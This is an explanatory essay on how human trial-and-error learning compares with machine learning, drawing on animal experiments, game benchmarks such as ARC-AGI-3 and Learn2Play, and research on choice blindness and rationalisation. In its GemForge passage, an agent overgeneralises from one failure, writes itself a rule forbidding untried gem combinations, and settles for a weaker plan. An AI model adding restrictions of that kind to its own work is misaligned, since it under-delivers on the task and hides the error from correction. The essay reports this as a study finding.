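# How Human Trial-and-Error Learning Differs from Machine Learning, and What That Means for Delegating Decisions

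## How people and machines learn, and what delegating a decision means

People learn by trial and error when they change what they do because of how their earlier actions turned out. A child who burns a hand on a stove keeps away from it afterwards, and a cook who oversalts the soup uses less next time. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs find patterns in data, so that programmers don't have to write out every rule. Such a program is built around a model, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model makes fewer errors or earns more reward. Banks, hospitals, courts and carmakers now use these models in decisions that people once made without them. The two kinds of learning are related, because computer scientists took one of their main methods from experiments on animals.

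### Trial and error in animals and people

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and timed their escapes. In one of the simplest boxes, pulling a wire loop near the front opened the door. The cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until they happened to catch the loop. One cat took 160 seconds on its first attempt, 30 on the second and 90 on the third, but never more than eight in the last four of its 24 attempts. In another box, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself, and the cats learned to do that too, although licking did not itself move the door. According to his law of effect, actions with pleasant results become more likely and actions with unpleasant results become less likely.

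Later psychologists turned the law into arithmetic. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, give a large part in that step to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats. A rat that has fully learned that one signal predicts an outcome learns nothing new about a second signal when Kamin adds it to the first. So it isn't enough for two events to occur together; the outcome has to come as a surprise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built this into a model in 1972, and for a single signal its simplest form is

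V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the reward the learner expects, r is the reward received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one experience changes the expectation. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. Suppose someone with a learning rate of 0.5 tries a new café with no expectations (V = 0), and counts a good coffee as 1 and a bad one as 0.

| Visit | Expected reward V | Reward r | Prediction error r − V | New V |
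|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The customer learns less from the second good coffee than from the first, having already half expected it to be good. The bad coffee then halves the customer's expectation. Neuroscientists still use the rule in this form. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies it to monkeys, setting V to zero at the start of each session, to test how closely their dopamine follows the prediction error.

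Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked dopamine to learning from reward in a 1997 paper. In macaques, between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. These responses match the sign of the error in the table. Other researchers later activated dopamine neurons in rats and restored the learning that Kamin's procedure prevents, which is better evidence than a correlation. Even so, Dudhabhate and Costa point out that many dopamine neurons do not behave this way, and that dopamine also takes part in learning without reward. They expect the field either to improve the framework a great deal or to abandon it.

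People's choices do not fit the rule well either. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points, with rewards that drifted over time. The best model built on the update rule predicted 60.6 per cent of the choices of people outside its training data, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. A neural network with a free-form memory of past trials reached 68.3 per cent. Letting the update take any mathematical form raised the rule-based model's score only to 60.8 per cent, so the rule probably needs a richer memory rather than a more complex formula. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* supports the same conclusion. In a task of this design, the latest reward for an option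 replaced its old value, which is equivalent to setting α to 1.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In most of them, people had to learn which of three actions was correct for each of several pictures. People avoided their past mistakes when they had two pictures to remember, but most of the datasets showed no such avoidance when there were six. The model that fitted best combined a quick but limited working memory with a slow process that strengthens whatever the person did before, rewarded or not. Neither part could learn a good strategy alone, but the two together could. The experiments were short laboratory games played for points, so the findings apply more to someone's first hour at a task than to long experience in a trade.

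Repetition of that kind is close to what psychologists call habit, which they contrast with planning. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace the distinction to Edward Tolman, who argued that rats in a maze form a map of it. Rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze, so they had already learned something before they received a reward.

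The standard test for telling habit from planning is to make a reward less appealing. An experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, makes that food unpalatable, and then watches whether the animal keeps pressing while no food arrives. An animal that is planning presses less, while one acting from habit keeps pressing because past rewards reinforced the action and the food's current value plays no part. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* gives the everyday example of a person who stops at the same coffee shop on the way to work. When the shop closes for maintenance, habit no longer helps, and the person has to work out that there is coffee at home. Researchers call habitual control model-free and planning model-based, where "model" means the learner's picture of how the world works. The two are harder to tell apart in people than in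 rats. Dolan and Dayan report one experiment in which long training made people insensitive to the reward's loss of value, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* covers five experiments that failed to produce habits.

### How a machine's numbers change

Most training uses gradient descent, which can be shown with a model that has one weight. The model predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a weight w, which starts at 1. For a two-kilometre ride that costs 6 euros, it predicts 2 euros. That is 4 euros too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error with respect to w as 2 × distance × (prediction − fare), or 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The slope is negative, so raising w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 euros and the squared error falls to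 5.76. After many rides, w settles near the true price per kilometre.

The café rule is a step of this kind. The slope of ½(r − V)² with respect to V is −(r − V), so a step of size α against that slope changes V to V + α(r − V).

A language model learns to predict text by the same procedure, with billions of weights. Its error is large when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. The text supplies the right answer every time, as the taxi receipt did.

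A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. It acts and then receives a reward, sometimes many steps later, that shows only how well things went. Dolan and Dayan describe the problem in terms of the situations the learner can be in, the actions available in each, how actions lead from one situation to another, and the worth of each situation. The learner must find a policy, a choice of action for every situation, that collects the most reward in the long run. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the Rescorla–Wagner rule to handle delayed rewards by including the discounted value of the situations expected to come next in the value of the current one. Programs using their method learned to play backgammon and chess at master level. Q-learning, a closely related method, keeps a value for each action in each situation.

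AlphaZero, the board-game program DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a full-scale example of the cycle. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes two alternating phases. The program first plays games against itself, searching ahead to choose its moves, and then adjusts its weights based on those games in an optimisation phase.

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, unlike gradient descent on a body of text or reinforcement learning in a system like AlphaZero. If someone tells a language model that "blick" means red and "dax" means cup in an invented language, it can then translate "red cup" into that language. A new session starts without the invented words unless the software around the model has saved a note of them and adds it to the new prompt.

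### Where the simple contrast fails

Machines can learn by doing, as people do, and not only from records of what others did. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it found all of the most common human openings this way. Machines can also plan. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second while choosing a move.

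People learn a great deal without trial and error. Driving instructors tell learners what a red light means, apprentices watch and copy, and children pick up most of their words from hearing other people talk.

The remaining differences are narrower. Machines usually need far more experience than people do. People act on theories about why things happen, which they can apply to cases with no recorded examples. After acting, they also rationalise by constructing beliefs and desires that would have made the action reasonable, and they often adopt them. A machine in training has a goal that someone specified as a number, while people's aims are often vague and can change as they go along.

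Feedback differs too, though this depends more on the learner's situation than on whether the learner is a person or a machine. A lender finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Finally, one trained system can run in thousands of copies, so a correction or a fault reaches all of them at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes individually.

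### How much experience each needs

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts the total by age 13 at somewhere between 100 million and a billion. Qwen2.5, an older family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). That is at least 18,000 times the total for a 13-year-old and about 450,000 times the upper limit for a three-year-old. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training text into years of childhood by assuming 30,000 words a day and treating tokens roughly as words.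 At that rate, a child would need about 1.6 million years to hear as much text as Qwen2.5 was trained on.

Frank also found that children learn words more efficiently as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a few years later a child can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. He fitted a model to parents' reports on 1,841 children in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. His estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3, and even the lowest means that doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. When he trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed around 1.

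The contrast is striking, but it depends on how well the curves fit, on what parents reported, and on GPT-2, a design from 2019. Frank notes that language models do develop in-context learning, though typically only after training on vastly more text than a child hears. After that much training, a large model today may well pick up "ibex" from a single sentence.

The comparison is rougher for chess. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero played about 20 million training games before reaching superhuman play, and about 44 million in all. A professional who played ten games every day for forty years, a generous estimate, would play 146,000. On that assumption, AlphaZero needed well over a hundred careers' worth of games to surpass the best humans, and it played them in about four hours.

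Which learner is quicker therefore depends on whether one counts games or hours. Counting games also somewhat overstates how quickly the professional learns, because professionals start with openings that earlier players worked out over centuries, while AlphaZero had to find them for itself. The number of attempts a learner needs matters most where attempts are scarce or mistakes do harm. A program can lose a million games of chess against itself without harming anyone, but no hospital can provide a million missed tumours for it to learn from.

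### Delegation and advice

Delegating a decision to a system means letting its output settle the matter unless someone steps in. If the system's output is only advice, a person still has to decide. For example, when an email filter marks a message as suspicious but leaves it in the inbox, the reader still chooses whether to open it. When the filter moves the message to the junk folder, the decision has been delegated, because the message stays there if the reader does nothing. The same filter, with the same weights and error rate, can be used either way.

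Even if a filter only marks messages, a reader who deletes every marked message without looking has in effect delegated the decision to it. Delegation also changes what people find out afterwards. A reader who never opens the junk folder will not discover a job offer that went there, so the filter will not be corrected.

Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge 95 out of 100 applications correctly. One view is that how they learned does not matter, because the applicant wants a correct decision. People mostly ask where a surgeon trained because it helps predict how the operation will go, so the training seems irrelevant once the results are known.

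But results are known only for the cases someone has checked, and how a decider learned is evidence about the rest. The officer and the model may fail on different people, and their decisions may differ completely when the economy changes and applications stop resembling the old ones. Even if they were equally accurate in every possible case, one might be able to tell a refused applicant why and the other might not. How a decider learned may therefore matter because it predicts mistakes nobody has seen yet, or because people are owed something besides a correct answer, such as an explanation.

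## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

AlphaZero knew the rules of chess before it began its 20 million training games, the sort of figure people have in mind when they claim that machines need far more practice than humans. Trial and error is harder when the player also has to discover the rules. Newly invented games test this well because neither people nor programs have played them before. Several research groups ran such tests in 2026, counting the moves or attempts that people and machines needed. Programs that started from nothing did far worse than people, while the best language models now come close to people or beat them.

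### Games without instructions

The best-known test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation wants to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a pointer to select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win.

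The designers assumed only what they expect everyone to know already: that objects persist and block one another, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". Each game's first level is easy and introduces the basic moves, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers required that random key-pressing win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they accepted some luck on the first level.

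ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public who attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize calls the games 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one.

Individual players often failed. Across the 25 games with public results, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the game labelled r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. ARC Prize reworked or dropped games that too few testers could solve, so the 100 per cent figure partly reflects how it picked the games.

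### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, and not only whether the player wins. The score for one level is

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and a is the number the machine took. If the human median is 20 actions and the machine needs 40, the ratio is 20/40 = 0.5 and the score is 0.5² = 0.25, or 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops the machine at 100 actions, five times the human median, where the score is 4 per cent. It also caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky solution cannot lift the score for a whole game.

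Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A machine that completes the first three levels using as many actions as people do, then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. A machine that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. A low score can therefore mean either that the machine never worked out the game or that it used too many actions in doing so.

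The human figure is harder to match than it looks, because its median excludes people who never completed a level. However, only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write pages of reasoning between two moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, but not how much thinking or money it takes to use that experience well.

### From under 1 per cent to nearly all of it

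When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation keeps off the public site. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. The two models' successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.18 per cent and 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by those two models with AI tools, then checked the findings by hand. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but did not work out how to use it. The models also mistook new games for existing ones. GPT-5.5 treated one new game as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

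In a game labelled ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, so winning did not expose it. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same games. A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step.

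### What the harness changes

A language model playing one of these games learns in context, so it can learn only from what the harness shows it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

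OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept and older material summarised instead of deleted, a procedure it calls compaction. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same scale. OpenAI was testing its own product, so it has an interest in the result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, which is one reason ARC Prize does not use them for official scores.

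ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion, though. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning between moves and condense long records. The scores below are for the semi-private games, and "reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

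| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting makes a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The difference between the two columns probably comes mostly from how well Astra can retain what it has already worked out.

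ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairer way to compare models from different companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The Provider Adapter is the closer match for a comparison with people, because the testers in San Francisco also remembered their reasoning between key presses.

A harness can also give a model too much help. In an earlier experiment, researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different because it gives the model no hints about any particular game.

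Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average it took 51.7 per cent fewer per level, or about ten actions where the typical successful player needed 20. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that machines might solve the games but still need much more exploration than people. It now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

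Astra uses few moves but is expensive to run. The 62.7 per cent run cost $26,098 and the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or roughly $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, that the same action always has the same effect, and that every game has a fixed goal, none of which is true of most of life. It also believes that leading models have trained on material from its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code in its reasoning without being given it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have earned its score by memorising solutions. Practice on large numbers of similar games could still have helped, and ARC Prize's account of the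 result does not cover what Astra trained on.

### The same games in a brain scanner

Comparing a machine's score with a median measures its efficiency, but reveals little about how it reaches that score. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several kinds of machine step by step. The human data came from 32 adults who learned six simple games in a brain scanner. In Bait, for example, the player pushes boxes into holes, fetches a key and reaches a door, and dies on touching an open hole. The players saw only coloured squares and symbols, and had to work out what they meant. Each game had nine levels, and players had 60 seconds for each level, however many times they won or lost.

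The researchers gave the same games to eight reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a chain of thought before they answer. They received the position of each coloured object as text, a record of their earlier moves and reasoning, and general hints about games of this type. The researchers compared these models with deep reinforcement learning systems, which start with an untrained neural network and adjust its weights as they play.

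The reasoning models found their first win on a level about as quickly as people did. Averaged across games, the median was 73 steps for people, 71 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 65 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The median for DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning system that learns action values without a model of the game, was 4,657.

Botos and colleagues report that reinforcement learning usually needed ten to a hundred times as many steps as the other players. The gap varied widely between games. DDQN needed about four times as many steps as people in one game and nearly 400 times as many in another. A second system, EfficientZero, learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to plan. It needed a median of only 173 steps, but it had first practised on three easier levels of each game. When the researchers counted that practice, its results were as far from the human results as DDQN's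 were.

These step counts include only the levels that a player eventually won, which makes weak players look more efficient than they are. The smallest Qwen model had a median of 61 steps, better than the human figure, but it solved just 12 of its 108 levels.

The share of levels solved also depends on which levels are counted. Across all levels, people solved 75 per cent and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65 per cent. A table in the paper's supplement gives V3.2 87 per cent and people 76 per cent, apparently because it leaves out levels that a model never reached. The human figure hardly changes because people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, whereas a model had to win twice in a row to advance. The 65 per cent figure therefore counts levels V3.2 never reached as unsolved, while the 87 per cent figure omits many of the later, more complicated levels. Neither figure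 can be compared cleanly with the human results, but both put the best models somewhere near the human range.

After their first win on a level, people took a median of 32 steps for each later win, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. The models' written reasoning shows that they took more steps because some of them replayed their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one. This tendency weakened as the Qwen models got larger and was almost absent from the DeepSeek models. In Collins's experiments, people also tended to repeat whatever they had done before.

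Memory mattered here too. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65 per cent of levels, but only 18 per cent when the researchers turned off the models' reasoning and left only past observations and actions in the record. This test removed both the reasoning and the record of it, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The brain scans are weaker evidence that people and models learn alike. The researchers fed recordings of human play to the models and used the models' internal activity to predict activity in the players' brains. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest reasoning models, and below 0.015 for the best reinforcement learning system. But the predictions were almost as good when the models saw only the most recent tenth of the game. The match therefore seems to reflect how a model represents the current scene, and Botos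 and colleagues do not interpret it as evidence of similar learning or planning.

### Getting better over several attempts

The people in San Francisco saw each game once. In most work, people return to the same kind of problem many times and try to do better. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 text games whose rules go against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Players had ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI tools or code, and the highest scorers received extra pay. The machines were agents, which are language models that take actions through a harness.

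Scores in the table are scaled so that 100 is the highest known or estimated score for a game. "Best attempt" is a player's highest score, "average attempt" is the player's average score across all attempts, and "gain per attempt" is the slope of a line fitted through those scores.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +7.33 |
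| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +5.13 |
| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +2.72 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players beat every agent. But their "Human Top-1" score combines the best player from each game, picked from 21 to 30 people after the results were in, while the agents' scores are averages over three runs. The average participant reached 43.6, a little over half the score of the best agent. Even the top players had a lower average across attempts than any of the four agents in the table. So the best people still find better solutions than the best agents, but for these games a leading agent is a better choice than a typical student.

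The harness again made a large difference. Opus 5 scored 74.5 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 81.8 in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex. When Opus 5 kept no record of earlier attempts, its score fell by about one point per attempt.

It is less clear what kind of record works best, because the results differ by model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored higher with the full history of past games than with any of the four methods that turned the history into lessons, prompts or routines. Opus 5 scored higher with two of those methods than with the full history.

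Li and colleagues also found that people varied their play more than agents did from one attempt to the next. On a scale where 1 means identical, the actions in two consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33 per cent), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22 per cent).

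This is weak evidence that people and machines differ in general. The people were the top three players of each game, and players chosen for their high peaks would be expected to recover often. The agents all ran on Opus 5 with six simple memory methods, one of which kept nothing between attempts, and did not include the stronger Claude Code setup. There were also only 39 human cases, so the difference in recovery could be due to chance.

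The records of individual games show more about how agents go wrong. In GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. One agent tried combining two higher-grade gems, jade and opal, once and got worthless slag. Its method for learning between attempts then rewrote its instructions to forbid all combinations of higher-grade gems, including some it had never tried. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over five attempts. Another Opus 5 agent drew a similar conclusion from one failure and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

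An agent that adopts a rule of this kind stops trying the combinations that would prove the rule wrong, so the rule goes uncorrected. Similarly, a person who never opens the junk folder doesn't find the messages that were wrongly sent there.

People stop looking too. In Model Auditor, where players work out a machine's hidden rules by testing it, the two best human players ran dozens of tests in their early attempts and almost none by the end. The records do not show whether they were tired, bored or confident. Opus 5, by contrast, wrote programs to find rules that fitted the results and to check whether other rules also fitted.

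Half of the games changed their characters, objects or layouts between attempts but kept the same hidden rules, so a player could carry over an understanding of the rules but not a memorised winning move. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and must infer his tastes from what he accepts. One agent running on the small model GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its attempts, even though the king had both accepted and refused dishes in that position. An Opus 5 agent worked out which properties the king wanted and looked for dishes with those properties on each new menu.

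Overall, when the surroundings changed, Opus 5's gain per attempt in OpenCode fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison with people, so it does not show whether people transfer their knowledge better.

### Which trials to count

Like DDQN, other programs that train from scratch need far more trials than people. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, gave 20 people 100 seconds on each of eight games and trained two standard reinforcement learning programs on the same games. The better program needed a million steps to match the average human score in a version of Flappy Bird, and 81 million in CoinRun, a running and jumping game. On two of the games, neither program ever matched people. Truong and colleagues did not tune the programs to each game. Doing so might narrow the gap, but is unlikely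 to close one that large.

As with AlphaZero, the gap looks different when measured in time rather than steps. On one computer with four graphics processors, the researchers' software runs about 350,000 steps a second with this type of network, so 81 million steps take about four minutes.

The claim no longer holds for current language models in small, closed games. The leading models work out such games in about as many moves as people need, and Astra used about half as many with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

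These models do have prior knowledge, however, since much of their training text presumably deals with games, puzzles and the way objects behave. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control for what the models learned from it. People have prior knowledge too. Someone playing Flappy Bird for the first time already knows that things fall, and probably knows that hitting a pipe is bad. The human players' 100 seconds do not include the years in which they learned this, just as Astra's move count does not include its training.

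Whether to count a model's earlier training depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know whether machines can learn from as little experience as people has to include it, and by that measure people are still far ahead. A company deciding whether to give a trained model a new task can mostly ignore it, because that training is already over. The company needs to know how many mistakes the model will make while it learns the task. For that company, the general objection that machines need millions of examples is out of date.

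The earlier training also matters to the company because it affects which mistakes the model makes. GPT-5.5 mistook a new game for Breakout because its training had covered Breakout. A model may learn quickly when a task resembles its training and be confidently wrong when the resemblance is only superficial. These games can't settle whether past data can be enough for something truly new.

The games are also unusually good for learning. The player sees the result of every action immediately, can start again after a mistake and harms nobody by losing. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it cannot replay the loan with a different decision. Astra's small number of moves is therefore good evidence about tasks where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm, such as finding a fault in a copy of a computer program. It is much weaker evidence about lending, where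 even a quick learner has to wait for the outcome.

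## Giving reasons for a choice already made

A player who loses a game can see that a move failed. Knowing why they made the move helps them do better next time, but people can be wrong about their reasons without realising it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

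Most people accepted the wrong photograph and explained why they had chosen it. They noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13 per cent) at once, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more switches than people who had two or five seconds. Whether the two faces were alike made no difference.

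Some explanations fitted only the face that had been switched in, as when someone chose a blonde woman and then credited the choice to her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch, and found no difference between those that did and those that did not. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

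In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had drawn a broader conclusion from earlier experiments. They argued that people are often unaware of what caused their behaviour, and explain it with everyday theories about why people do such things. In their view, even people who name the right cause have usually inferred it rather than observed it in themselves.

### Noticing without saying so

Later experiments suggest that people notice more than they mention. In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and in eight of the 30 trials the computer then showed them the one they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice. They objected at once to 56.4 per cent of the switches. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to mark the switched pairs on a sheet,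 which brought the total identified to 92.1 per cent.

Ten of the 41 people never objected aloud, but on average they marked 6.7 of the eight switched pairs. Nine of the ten said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing them. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more at a switched picture than at the right one, even in trials where the person didn't object.

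The marking test is weaker evidence of noticing than it looks, because someone who has just learned of the trick may remember both their choice and the picture they saw, and compare the two for the first time. Still, 30 of the 41 mentioned the wrong pictures before anyone explained the experiment. The switches were also easier to notice than in 2005, because there were more of them and no sleight of hand. Politeness may also keep some people from reporting a switch. In three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

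But reluctance to speak up does not explain everything. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, gave 80 people a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face", so that objecting took one click. People still accepted the wrong face in 77 per cent of switched trials. In another condition, the researchers made the mouse cursor veer to the wrong side of the screen and then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59 per cent of the time. They seem to have taken the cursor's movement as evidence of their preference.

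The 13 per cent figure from 2005 therefore probably understates how many people noticed, and the true rate depends heavily on the set-up. This matters a great deal to a psychologist studying self-knowledge, but less to someone who has to rely on an explanation, because eight of the ten silent participants knew the picture was wrong and still gave reasons for choosing it.

### How an invented reason could be useful

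In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman asks why people would have evolved to give reasons for choices they have already made. Cushman defines rationalisation as rational action in reverse. The person starts with something already done and works back to beliefs and desires that would fit it, rather than using beliefs and desires to work out what to do.

Rationalisation would help no one if all actions came either from sound reasoning or from mistakes. It would add nothing to sound reasoning, and it would spread a mistake from a person's actions to their beliefs. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake. The sensible response is to turn round. Someone who rationalises decides instead that they never wanted cookies, or that the cookies must be in the living room. They still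 have no cookies, and they now have a false belief too.

But people also act from instinct, habit and social norms, and Cushman's argument depends on these. Natural selection shaped the instincts, rewards shaped the habits, and norms survived partly because the groups that kept them did well. All three tend to produce useful behaviour without any reasoning by the person, so they contain information that the person may not hold as a belief.

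Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct. The infant does not yet believe that heights are dangerous. After pulling back, it may come to believe this, or to want to keep away from edges, because either would make sense of what it just did. The belief about heights is true, but it is false as an explanation of the action because the infant did not hold it when it pulled back. He calls the result a "useful fiction".

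People can also apply a belief more widely than the behaviour it came from. In Fiji, a taboo keeps pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which contain toxins that are especially risky for a fetus or an infant. Most women follow the taboo because it is the norm. A woman who concludes from her own avoidance that the seafood is dangerous can also keep it from her baby and from sick relatives, whom the taboo does not cover.

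Habits are a harder case for Cushman because people form habits and beliefs from the same experiences. Someone who switches on the light without thinking already knows what the switch does. He replies that people forget the experience and keep the habit, much as they may remember disliking a restaurant but not what they ate there. A habit can also reflect the value of an action that people missed when planning, because they plan only so far ahead. A tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving may never have worked out why it helps. If she decides that her aim was to attack while her opponent was off balance, she has a new goal to use in other plans.

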